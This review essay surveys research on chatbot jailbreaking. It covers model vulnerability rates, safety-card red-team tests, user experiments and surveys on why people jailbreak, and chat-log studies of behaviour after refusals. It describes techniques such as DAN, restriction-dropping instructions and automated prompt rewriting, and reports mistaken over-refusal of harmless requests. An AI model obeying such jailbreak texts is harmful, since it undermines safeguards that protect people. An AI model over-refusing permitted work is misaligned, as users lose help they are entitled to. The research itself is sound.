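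The paper claims that more capable models can be more vulnerable. Among Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from 0.9% on Claude Haiku and 1.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 1.9% on GPT-4 to 0.6% on GPT-4.5. The researchers say only that capability goes with vulnerability in some model families, and their data support that for one family of five models. The data do not show that capability was the cause, because each company also changed its safety training between models.

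Part of the rise may also come from how the researchers sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers and a "neutral" group of partial or ambiguous ones. On Claude 4 Sonnet, 59% of replies were neutral, against 29% on GPT-4.5. A model that helps with the harmless part of a request will give more replies near the border between neutral and harmful, and small differences in how people sort them could then shift a success rate of a few per cent. The study also didn't measure how often each model would have answered the bare question, so one can't tell how much the jailbreak texts added.

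### The models of late 2026

AI companies now test their models against attacks much stronger than anything on Jailbreak Chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes two kinds of test. The first uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, written by other AI models that were instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra could not do well on them just by having seen that attacker's style before.

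In the second test, the attacker holds a conversation and adjusts to each reply. OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. This is a strict standard, because a model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt would have only a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 independent attempts.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap arose because OpenAI wrote the fixed test prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models, so its extra resistance did not come simply from refusing more of everything.

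OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone. The public product adds classifiers, and staff look for abuse in past conversations. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk. The same prompt can therefore fail for one user and work for another, so a forum comment that a prompt "still works" is even less reliable than it was in 2023.

An outside test in the autumn showed why layers of safeguards matter. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, before its November release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while versions with all safeguards on refused every request throughout the testing. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused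 them all even without the classifiers.

Independent researchers use automated attacks too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports hundreds of thousands of attempts to get three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

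Unlike a student with a copied prompt, these attackers write a new text for each target and try again after every failure. A model that withstands most of their attempts should have little trouble with a prompt from 2023, which its makers have had three years to study. OpenAI also rechecks each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. An old shared prompt pasted into a leading chatbot today will therefore probably fail to get dangerous content. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have published a test of the 2023 prompts on the models of late 2026.

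It applies less well to other cases. Forum users write new prompts, and some may work for a while. Older and less protected models are still available. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's report concern biology, violence and hacking, so they are weak evidence about swearing, love scenes or a mistaken refusal to predict a basketball game.

OpenAI also tested whether users could override the instructions of the company that runs a product, which is more relevant to tutors that withhold answers. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts, so bluntly telling a tutor built on it to forget its instructions should rarely work. But a student can also get the solution without challenging those instructions, by asking for enough hints to piece it together.

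### Whether the answers are any good

An answer can count as a success in these tests and still be useless, because most of them check only whether the model replied to the question. Researchers have good reason not to check whether dangerous instructions would work.

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics or biology. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers anyway and checked whether they were correct. On the models trained to refuse mathematics, all eight jailbreaks got past the refusal, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%. The loss varied between jailbreaks, but some loss appeared consistently across their five sets of questions.

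This test comes closer to a student's situation than any one with bomb-making questions. The model can do the schoolwork, but the jailbreak makes its answers worse. A student who needed the jailbreak because they couldn't solve the problem would also struggle to notice that the solution is wrong.

The content of the old shared prompts is another reason to doubt them. Several popular ones, including DAN, told the chatbot to make something up rather than admit that it did not know. Others demanded a swear word in every sentence. Given one of these, GPT-3.5 answered a question about unexplained joint pain by swearing, recommending painkillers and then suggesting that the user cut off an arm. In Yu and colleagues' test, the best of five replies to a question averaged between 0.70 and 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 3, depending on the type of prompt. A score of 1 meant that the reply did not refuse but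 contained no useful information.

Newer models may lose less accuracy when jailbroken. The title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a paper that cites Nikolić and colleagues, states the opposite conclusion for the most advanced systems. A drop in accuracy measured in 2025 may therefore not apply to a jailbreak that works on a leading model now. Both findings could be right if stronger models can follow a long, strange set of instructions and still have enough ability left to solve the problem.

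In 2023, a jailbreak prompt was a poor way to get correct homework answers. It could make the chatbot refuse a question it would have answered if asked plainly, or give a made-up answer instead of a factual one. People who used jailbreak prompts for fun had less to lose, since they often wanted an absurd reply.

### Writing a prompt from scratch

Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth to test whether ordinary users could write their own jailbreak prompts. All of them had used ChatGPT before. The group included 50 men and 42 women. Of the 92, 59 (64%) were between 18 and 25, another 24 were between 26 and 35, and nine were between 36 and 45.

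Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or less counted as novices, and the 46 who chose 6 or more counted as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and the other half had to work without AI help, which made four groups of 23.

The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5 to help create a believable fake news story, in as much detail as possible. They chose this task because police had arrested someone for making fake news with ChatGPT. They explained what a jailbreak prompt was but showed no examples, so that participants would not imitate them. Each attempt had to fit in a single new conversation. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card.

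Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake news story, although the researchers had just explained that jailbreak prompts were for requests a chatbot would refuse. Only 11 experts began this way. All of these direct requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the chatbot to override its restrictions, and those attempts also failed.

Forty-one experts then imitated well-known jailbreak prompts to some degree, and many reused names and phrases from prompts such as DAN. Novices came up with similar general ideas on their own, but their prompts were more varied, possibly because they had fewer famous examples in mind. Some novices obtained detailed stories.

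The annotators scored the replies on the same scale of 0 to 3. The researchers compared each person's best score, and also the total of all their scores, which rewarded people who succeeded repeatedly. They present the results for the four groups mainly in charts:

| Group (23 people each) | Best score | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI help | Some reached detailed answers; some never got past a refusal | Generally lower |
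| Novices with AI help | Much the same; some never got past a refusal | Generally lower |
| Experts without AI help | More often 2 or 3 | Generally higher |
| Experts with AI help | More often 2 or 3 | Generally higher |

AI help made no statistically significant difference to the best scores. The reported p-value was 0.1159, meaning that if the help had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The reported test statistic, −1.4373, would ordinarily give a p-value nearer 0.15, which is also not significant. With 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nine participants asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak prompt for them, and it refused.

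Yu and colleagues conclude that users often succeeded regardless of their expertise. That is fair if it means that novices could succeed, but experts did better on both measures. Participants also rated their own expertise, with a 5 counting as novice and a 6 as expert, and few rated themselves 8 or higher. The study therefore compares people who felt they knew a little about jailbreaking with people who felt they knew somewhat more.

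Participants needed persistence to succeed. The researchers later gave 766 failed attempts from the experiment, more than eight per participant, to an automated system. It rewrote them repeatedly and turned 729 into prompts that produced fake news. Few people would have the patience to do that at home, and such a program belongs with expert attacks rather than with what ordinary users do.

The experiment is also dated, because GPT-3.5 was far easier to get past than current models. No comparable experiment with novices on a model from late 2026 seems to exist. Participants had to get a convincing fake news story, which cannot be a wrong answer in the way that a solution to an equation can. A novice who succeeded at this would not necessarily have got a correct answer to a question that GPT-3.5 refused.

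The experiment measured ability and can't show why people try to get past refusals. The researchers chose the content, so a participant who got the story had not shown any wish to read or publish one. They also asked for as much detail as possible and set no end point. Outside a laboratory, someone who keeps going after a successful answer may be curious about the system, but these participants may only have wanted to do the task well. Even the 39 novices who began with a direct request are hard to interpret. At home, some of them might have given up after the first refusal, and others might never have asked for a fake news story.

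## Surveys and interviews on why people try

Yu and colleagues chose what the novices in their experiment would try to get. Researchers have mostly learned why people attempt jailbreaks of their own accord by asking them. Grosse and Ebert asked a broad sample of British adults in the summer of 2024. Inie and colleagues had asked 28 enthusiasts a year and a half earlier and got rather different answers.

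### A survey that avoided the word "jailbreak"

Grosse and Ebert recruited 3,270 adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, except that it had 30 too few Asian people over 55. In a one-minute screening survey, 1,166 people (35.7%) said they used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 1,043 completed the main survey. The researchers removed 137 who failed a quality check, finished implausibly fast or turned out not to use chatbots. That left 906 people, more than nine in ten of whom used ChatGPT.

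Grosse and Ebert asked about jailbreaking in steps to avoid using the word. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer or to do a task, and gave the example of a chatbot replying that it was not allowed to answer. People who said yes explained how they had noticed. They then said whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused, and if so, why.

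Three volunteers who tested the questionnaire beforehand while thinking aloud found exactly these four questions unclear. They also pointed out that the researchers' original list of two reasons left out testing boundaries, which became the most common answer in the survey.

| | People | Share of all 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question about refusals | 834 | 92.1% |
| Had met at least one refusal | 351 | 38.7% |
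| Said whether they had tried to get past one | 338 | 37.3% |
| Had tried | 231 | 25.5% |

The 231 people who had tried are 25.5% of all 906 respondents, 27.7% of the 834 who answered the question about refusals, and 65.8% of the 351 who had ever encountered a refusal. Grosse and Ebert variously describe the result as a fourth, 27%, 28% and "nearly a third". They don't explain why 72 answers to the question about refusals are missing. The 13 people missing at the next step may have ticked "I am not sure".

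The one-quarter figure measures how common the behaviour was among regular users. If those 906 were typical of weekly users, about 9% of all British adults used a chatbot weekly and had tried at least once to get past a refusal. The two-thirds figure is more informative about how people react to a refusal, but it isn't the share of refusals that people contested, because someone who met fifty refusals and argued with one of them counts as having tried.

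The answer options were also coarse. People could say they had tried "once" or "frequently", with nothing in between, and the paper reports the second group as having tried several times. Some of the refusals may not have been refusals, since 47 people said they had noticed the refusal because the chatbot returned an error. The researchers did not ask what people wanted, how they went about it or whether it worked.

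### Nearly equal reasons

People could give more than one reason. Of the 231 people, 129 (56%) said they wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 (52%) wanted fun or entertainment, and 120 (52%) wanted the information. With a group of this size, each percentage could easily be off by six points, so the differences are too small to rank the three reasons.

The paper's counts of people who gave one, two or three reasons don't add up. It reports 191 people with one reason, 65 with two and 38 with three, which makes 294, but only 231 people had tried. The number with one reason should be 126. The three reasons received 370 ticks in total. People with two reasons account for 130 of these and people with three account for 114, which leaves 126 people with one reason. Adding the 65, the 38 and two people who wrote in their own reason gives 231.

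The printed 191 apparently combines the 126 people who gave one reason with the 65 who gave two. The paper's breakdown of the supposed single-reason group (83, 82 and 91) also includes people who gave two reasons, because it subtracts only the 38 people who ticked everything from each of the three totals. Grosse and Ebert are still right that most people gave only one reason, but only by a narrow majority (55%).

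Because of this error, one can't tell exactly how many people wanted only the information, but the totals give a range. Eighty-two people ticked information, either alone or with one other reason. Anywhere from none to all of the 65 people who ticked two reasons could have included information, so between 17 and 82 people ticked it alone. By their own account, then, between 7% and 35% of those who tried wanted only the information, while between 64% and 92% were at least partly exploring or having fun.

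One of the two written answers came from the novelist with the gory scene. The other came from someone who knew that the chatbot had misunderstood the request and "was doing nothing wrong". Both were objecting to what they saw as a mistaken refusal, which was not among the motives listed. Others who felt the same way would probably have ticked information as the nearest fit, so the 120 may include many people who believed their request was acceptable. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some information-seeking could come from frustration with a chatbot that performs badly.

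### Men, women and prediction

Men were twice as likely as women to have tried (168 of 520 men, or 32%, compared with 60 of 380 women, or 16%). People who felt more at ease with chatbots and the newest and longest-standing users were also more likely to have tried. Age made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Yet when Grosse and Ebert put these traits together in a regression, which estimates how much each one matters when the others are held constant, none of them predicted who would try (p = 0.3 for the whole model). This is surprising given the size of the gender gap. Some traits overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The regression may also have included only people who had met a refusal, since only they answered the question. In that case, men's higher rate would come mostly from meeting more refusals, and women who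 met one would have reacted in much the same way. Men in the sample were more likely to use chatbots for curiosity and entertainment in their free time, which could well lead to more refusals.

Grosse and Ebert found no significant gender difference in reasons either (p = 0.17), but their test compared the mix of reasons that each sex mentioned, and men mentioned more reasons per person. Counting people instead of mentions shows that only 21 of the 60 women (35%) named fun, compared with nearly 60% of the men. A gap that large would arise by chance about two times in a thousand, although it is weaker evidence when the comparison is chosen after seeing the numbers. About half of each sex wanted information, so that motive seems to be more evenly shared than fun.

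Students can't be separated from other respondents in the survey. Everyone surveyed was at least 18, the youngest age band was 18 to 34, and the questions covered chatbot use at work and in free time but not for study.

### Twenty-eight enthusiasts

Inie and colleagues conducted their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023 but did not publish them in *PLOS One* until January 2025. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video, nearly an hour per person, and asked participants to demonstrate an attack live if they were willing. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what participants tell them instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. They thought precise counts would mislead, so they used "most" for more than 14 of the 28 participants and "many" for between 7 and 13.

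Most participants did it for fun. One had wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters and instead got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, which he found much funnier. Curiosity also drove much of the activity, and many participants were concerned about the harm chatbots might do. One wanted people to understand that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Outside rewards also played a part. Some participants tested models for a living, one hoped to be hired to do so, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

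The researchers recruited the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others, which favours such answers. "We basically just asked the people who are good at this," Inie told PsyPost (Dolan, 2025, *LLM red teamers*). This is a sensible way to collect techniques, which was one of the study's main aims, but a poor way to find out what motivates people in general.

Recruiting from forums can greatly overstate how many people try to get past refusals out of curiosity. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people try, of whom 800 want the content and 200 are curious about the system. People who wanted a sex scene or a finished essay have little reason to post about it, so perhaps one in a hundred does. Curious people like to show what they have found, so perhaps one in five does. The forums would then contain 8 content-seekers and 40 curious people. A researcher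 who recruited there would find that five in six were curious, when the true figure was one in five. Asking those people for further names would skew the sample more, since they would mostly suggest others like themselves.

Participants' jobs also suggest an unusual group. They included research scientists, software engineers, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and staff of Microsoft and Google, although one participant did inventory at a cannabis farm. At least eight had doctorates. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

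Inie and colleagues narrowed their study further by how they defined the activity. They called it "red teaming", which means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses, and defined it as done without malice. They mostly left out participants' everyday uses of chatbots, such as looking for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. They acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. One participant did mention cheating at homework, but in a list of harms that chatbots make possible.

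Both studies found curiosity and fun among the motives, one in people who do this as a serious hobby and the other in ordinary weekly users, so recruitment alone can't explain them. The studies differ on the other motives. Concern about harm mattered to many of the 28, but neither of the two British respondents who wrote in a reason mentioned it. This concern is probably rare outside enthusiasts, although some respondents who shared it may have ticked "exploring boundaries". About half of the British group wanted information, which is not among the main motives that Inie and colleagues describe.

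### Tricking as play on Reddit

In *Interrogating AI*, Nikghalb and Cheng (2025) took a third approach, inferring motives from what people posted. They collected the 10,866 posts on r/ChatGPT up to 9 January 2023. They first looked at the 200 posts with the most comments, but these were mostly about controversies, so they drew a random sample of 372 instead.

They sorted the sample into 124 posts that were not about using ChatGPT for anything in particular, 47 about practical uses and 201 (54%) about playful ones. They then divided the playful posts into six types, and a post could belong to more than one:

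| Type of playful post | What the user did | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Asked ChatGPT for its "opinions", often about itself | 62 |
| Jesting | Asked for nonsense or jokes | 49 |
| Imitating | Had it play a person, animal or object | 44 |
| Challenging | Looked for its limits and mistakes | 37 |
| Tricking | Tried to deceive it, mostly to get round restrictions | 27 |
| Contriving | Had it invent something | 11 |

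The 27 tricking posts are 13% of the playful posts and 7% of the whole sample. In 14 of them, the user told ChatGPT to drop its restrictions, often with a version of DAN. In ten others, the user changed the stated purpose of the request, and in the remaining three, the user changed its language.

In some of the posts, the user could hardly have needed the answer. One user asked ChatGPT to answer as if it had no restrictions, then asked only what its biggest pet peeve was. Another asked for a hateful letter addressed to OpenAI. Both requests look like boundary testing or a joke.

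Nikghalb and Cheng's study does not show that tricking a chatbot is usually playful, because they looked for tricking only among playful posts. They defined a post as playful if it served no practical purpose outside the AI. A student's post about getting past a refusal in order to finish an assignment would have been among the 47 practical posts, which they did not analyse further. They also replaced any post marked "not safe for work", which removed much of the sexual material that content-seekers might want. Finally, Reddit users choose which exchanges to post, and funny exchanges make better posts than useful ones.

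The 27 posts covered early adopters at a time when almost anything ChatGPT did was new, but they are still good evidence that play was a visible part of getting past refusals in its first six weeks. The researchers ended the period there because OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 9 January, and they thought the tighter restrictions would limit playful use.

### The missing survey of students

No one appears to have published a survey of school pupils or university students about why they try to get past a refusal. This is a serious gap because students have a motive that most of the British adults lacked, which is the need to hand in a particular answer by a deadline.

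The survey that comes closest to asking why people try to get past refusals is *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), a Google-sponsored survey of about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France, carried out in November and December 2025. The questionnaire, from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, includes items on how often a chatbot refuses to respond and on what teenagers would be likely to do if a chatbot "can't or won't" help: rephrase the question, try a different chatbot or give up on getting help from AI.

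These questions measure behaviour well but can't separate the motives. "Can't or won't" covers both a chatbot that lacks an ability and one that is following a rule. A teenager who rephrases may be making a vague question clearer or disguising a forbidden one. Trying a different chatbot is a better sign of wanting the content. A separate question about how often teenagers "play and mess around" gives both joking with a chatbot and testing its limits as examples, so it mixes entertainment with curiosity, and it doesn't mention refusals.

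The same questionnaire asks how often teenagers use chatbots for assignments that they don't know how to do, don't have time for or don't care about. If teenagers who often do this were also the most likely to switch chatbots after a refusal, that would be indirect evidence of content-seeking. The evidence would still be about general chatbots, and a student who presses a tutoring chatbot that withholds answers for a solution may have quite different reasons from one who asks ChatGPT for something its rules forbid.

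### Whether to believe stated curiosity

Grosse and Ebert preferred to call jailbreaking "exploring a new technology", and their data give that name some support. At least 64% of the people who had tried it were partly exploring or having fun, and half had tried only once, which fits curiosity about a new gadget. The word "jailbreaking" also suggests an attack, but some of these people only wanted the chatbot to do something harmless. Grosse and Ebert concluded that companies probably do not need to defend strictly against every case, and proposed that a chatbot might sometimes offer an experimental mode with looser limits.

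The new name has weaknesses too. Many users are no longer new to chatbots. By late 2025, 47% of the American teenagers surveyed by Bickham and colleagues had been using them for at least a year. In the British survey, the longest-standing users were among those most likely to have tried, which would be surprising if people stopped once they had satisfied their curiosity. The name also doesn't cover the 120 people who said they wanted the information.

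A more basic difficulty is that people may not give their real reasons. Curiosity sounds better than wanting pornography or a finished essay, so people who wanted the content may say they were curious. The survey's wording made this easy, because someone who wanted a chatbot to write a sex scene was also, in a sense, exploring its capabilities and could tick that box without lying. People also give respectable reasons to the chatbot itself when they write good-purpose prompts.

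Of the British adults who had tried, 52% said they wanted the information at least in part. The true figure could be as high as 91% if everyone who ticked exploring but not information was hiding a wish for content. Nothing suggests that they all were. The survey was anonymous, "to obtain desired information" is an innocent phrase, and about half the group ticked it. Some people may also have ticked information because it sounded more sensible than fun. The answers show mixed and overlapping motives, and that is probably close to the truth for this group.

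Students may be more inclined than other users to hide that they wanted the answer. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025), some students described looking at a solution as cheating even though the researchers had explicitly allowed it. A student who feels that way will be reluctant to admit trying to get a forbidden answer, especially if a teacher is running the survey. A student's claim to have been "just seeing what it would do" therefore deserves more doubt than the same claim from an anonymous adult.

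Even honest people can be wrong about their reasons. Someone who first wanted an answer but ended up laughing at the reply might remember only the laughing. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had ever tried, then asked once about their motivation for all the attempts they could remember. The 103 people who gave two or three reasons may have had them all at the same moment, or a different one each time.

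A better survey would ask what people requested in their most recent attempt, what they did when the chatbot answered, and whether they looked for the same thing elsewhere. These details are easier to remember than a motive and harder to embellish. Researchers could also ask students what their classmates do. The Digital Wellness Lab already asks teenagers how often they follow their school's AI policies and how often they think other students do. A large gap between the two answers would suggest that teenagers understate their own rule-breaking, although they may also overestimate their classmates'.

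## What chat logs show people doing after a refusal

Chat logs are better evidence than surveys of what people do after a chatbot refuses, because they record what people typed and in what order, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *WildChat* describes the largest public collection, about a million conversations from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses. The conversations came from a service hosted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users needed no account, but they had to let the researchers publish their conversations.

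### Seven known prompts in a million conversations

The researchers searched the logs for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts and treated each IP address as one user:

| Type of prompt | Times used | Addresses | Uses per address | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, most used | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| DAN | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| Sexual content, second | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3% |
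| Sexual content, third | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.9% |
| Imitation of a forum user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.8% |
| Other | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.4% |
| Other | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.2% |

The seven prompts appear 9,845 times in total. Even if each use came in a separate conversation, those conversations would make up less than 1% of the collection, although the search left out less famous prompts. About two thirds of the uses involved the three prompts whose names indicate sexual content.

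DAN appeared at the most addresses, but people used it only about four times each on average, compared with 18 times for the leading sexual prompt. Someone who pastes in the same text 18 times presumably wants the output and is no longer testing whether the prompt works. A few very heavy users could account for these averages, though.

The last column is *WildChat*'s success rate, which counts a prompt as successful only if the reply was flagged. A prompt for erotica produces flagged text almost whenever it works, but someone who pastes in DAN and asks for its pet peeve can get a full answer that no classifier would flag. DAN's low rate therefore partly reflects what people asked, and probably also OpenAI's efforts to block the best-known prompt.

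Many of the prompts were exact copies of texts circulating online, but it is hard to tell how many people used them. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied a later edition of the collection, with 4.8 million conversations, and often found nearly identical prompts at different network addresses. Some may have been copied from a common source, but the researchers thought the simpler explanation was that one person had used several networks. Counting addresses would then overstate the number of users. It can also understate the number, since hundreds of pupils at a school may share one address.

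This service's users were not typical chatbot users. In a sample of English conversations, 62% were about creative writing. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages, twice the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where visitors tried different models. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakHunter*, note that anonymous public services typically attract more jailbreak attempts than ChatGPT itself. Other visitors may have come because they had no easy alternative. A quarter of the conversations came from Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Students who could use ChatGPT for their essays had less reason to seek out a research site.

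### The next message

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at the next message users sent after a refusal. The study covers 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, drawn from the two collections. The latest conversations date from July 2025. An AI model judged whether the chatbot's first reply was a refusal. Kireyev then kept only conversations whose opening message had received at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool, because refusals are concentrated in those conversations.

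In the groups of conversations with enough data to analyse, the chatbot refused the opening request 22,242 times. The user sent another message in only 3,046 of those cases, or 14%. An AI model sorted these messages, along with 2,000 that users had sent after getting an answer:

| What the user did next | Per 1,000 refused conversations | Share of messages after a refusal | Share of messages after an answer |
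|---|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 863 | – | – |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 69 | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tried a jailbreak prompt, manipulation or threats | 23 | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 12 | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained without asking again | 10 | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanked the chatbot or made small talk | 3 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Something else | 2 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Sent a blank message | 18 | – | – |

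The first column is calculated from Kireyev's totals, and the percentages exclude blank messages. Among people who wrote something, rewording was three times as common as an open attempt to get round the refusal. Such attempts were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. They weren't all reactions to refusals, because they made up 6.5% of the messages that followed an answer.

Most people wrote nothing after a refusal, but many of them would have left even if the model had answered. Kireyev estimated how many from cases where a model refused a request in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another. If chance decided which users were refused, any difference in what they did next is an effect of the refusal. For one version of GPT-4, the published figures imply that about 14% of users wrote again after a refusal and that roughly 28% would have done so after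 an answer. The refusal therefore halved the number who continued, but about seven in ten users would have left even after an answer.

In seven of the 13 groups, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered users often exaggerates the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to send fewer messages whatever the reply. For Koala, a small open model, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the content of the request.

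This fits a result from Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at only about 1.2 out of 5, but they rated a chatbot that sometimes refused no lower overall than one that never did. They could not reply to a refusal, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reworded the question, argued or left.

The 14% from the logs is a share of all refused conversations, while the two thirds from the survey is the share of refused British adults who said they had ever tried again, so both figures can be right.

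### Starting again in a new conversation

Users who stop writing in one conversation may try again in another. Deshmukh and colleagues examined requests for stories, one of the most popular uses of the service. They identified 275,635 such prompts, grouped those with similar wording, and linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one in its group, which was usually the version the user had just changed. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier version was in a different conversation. Kireyev looks only at the next message in the same conversation, a method that would count many of these users as having left.

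Among requests for sensitive stories, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. People who resend a prompt after getting an answer may want another version of the story.

Among groups of similar prompts that included a jailbreak prompt, 83.1% began with one. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people typically use jailbreaks from the outset rather than in reaction to a refusal. This makes sense for people who already know what the chatbot will decline, which they may have learned from a refusal weeks earlier or from a forum.

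The figure is probably too high, though, because the researchers grouped prompts by comparing their first 300 tokens. If someone asked for a story, was refused, and then put a long jailbreak prompt in front of the same request, the two openings would differ. The second prompt would then start its own group and count as a first move, even though it was a reaction to the refusal.

The logs also show that a long series of attempts is not always an effort to get past refusals. Among users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit story prompts, groups of explicit prompts were 1.78 times as large as groups of non-explicit ones. Models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others, but the explicit groups were still 1.54 times as large when the comparison included only groups without any refusals. These users mostly kept going because they wanted more of the story.

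### Why rewording is not jailbreaking

People often reword their requests. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which participants added notes on how a conversation had gone, 61.5% of all conversations and 69.4% of those about academic coursework had at least one follow-up prompt. A second message from a student is therefore normal whether or not the chatbot has refused anything.

A reworded request may also ask for something different. A novelist who is refused a gory scene and then asks for it with the violence offstage has accepted the refusal and is asking for something the rules allow. A person who explains an ambiguous word is correcting a misunderstanding. Only someone who still wants the forbidden scene and disguises the request is trying to get past the guardrail. All three would go into Kireyev's largest category, so adding the 58.3% to the 19.5% would not give a rate of jailbreaking.

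Refusals often give users little help in choosing between these courses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that chatbots gave ethical reasons for 70% of refusals and no reason for 23%. GPT-4o, one of the models in the logs, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Without a reason, users have to guess whether the problem was the topic, the amount of detail or a single word. Several quick rewordings may look like a systematic search for a weakness when the user is guessing.

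### Students who saw the refusal coming

The people in these collections are mostly anonymous, but *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from people known to be undergraduates. The researchers paid 36 students at an American public university $10 each for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The histories were complete, so the researchers could follow each student from one conversation to the next.

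In the chat logs, students quickly learned when ChatGPT would say it could not do something. Such statements made up about 7% of the messages and used similar wording each time. Some students then changed the request. One asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about qualifications for a job in a student residence, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question, and got an outline followed by a sample answer. Another student asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book. ChatGPT said it could not see the images, the student replied "dumbass", and the conversation ended.

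ChatGPT had declined because it was an AI or because it lacked an ability, such as looking up current events, so neither student was trying to get past a safety rule. The first student wanted an interview answer, and asking for advice was a better way to put the question. The study therefore shows how students respond when a chatbot says, as expected, that it can't do something, and only by analogy how they would respond if it refused to do something it could do.

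Ammari and colleagues also tested whether these statements drove students away. Students used ChatGPT less in the week after seeing more of them, but those who saw more of them kept using it for longer overall. The researchers suggest that students who reworded their prompts stayed and the others left. That may be right, but the second result comes from a model with 23 explanatory variables and only 36 students, far too few to support it. Each history also ended when the student donated it, so the recorded end of a student's use was often just the donation date.

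The study is a good guide to ordinary use, but it doesn't reliably show how many students try jailbreaks, because students whose chat histories were full of jailbreak prompts may have been reluctant to share them with university researchers.

### Mistaken refusals

A user who tries again after a mistaken refusal is asking for help that the chatbot's own rules permit, so the retry means something different from one after a correct refusal.

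How often chatbots refuse by mistake depends heavily on the questions. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). The prompts were all harmless, but many looked dangerous at first glance, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. On XSTest, an older set of prompts, the models refused between 0.4% and 2.8%, and on OKTest and CoCoNot, none refused more than 1.7%. On FalseReject, a harder set, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

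Whether a chatbot refuses also depends on the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 harmless prompts about biological research, which the researchers gave each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. With the same standard wording, models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused almost nothing, even counting prompts not classed as harmless.

Filters outside the model can have the same effect. The biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked nearly all of a test on diagnosing rare diseases, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of it. The filter also blocked 305 answers to medical exam questions, 39 of them after the model had written a good deal of clinical reasoning.

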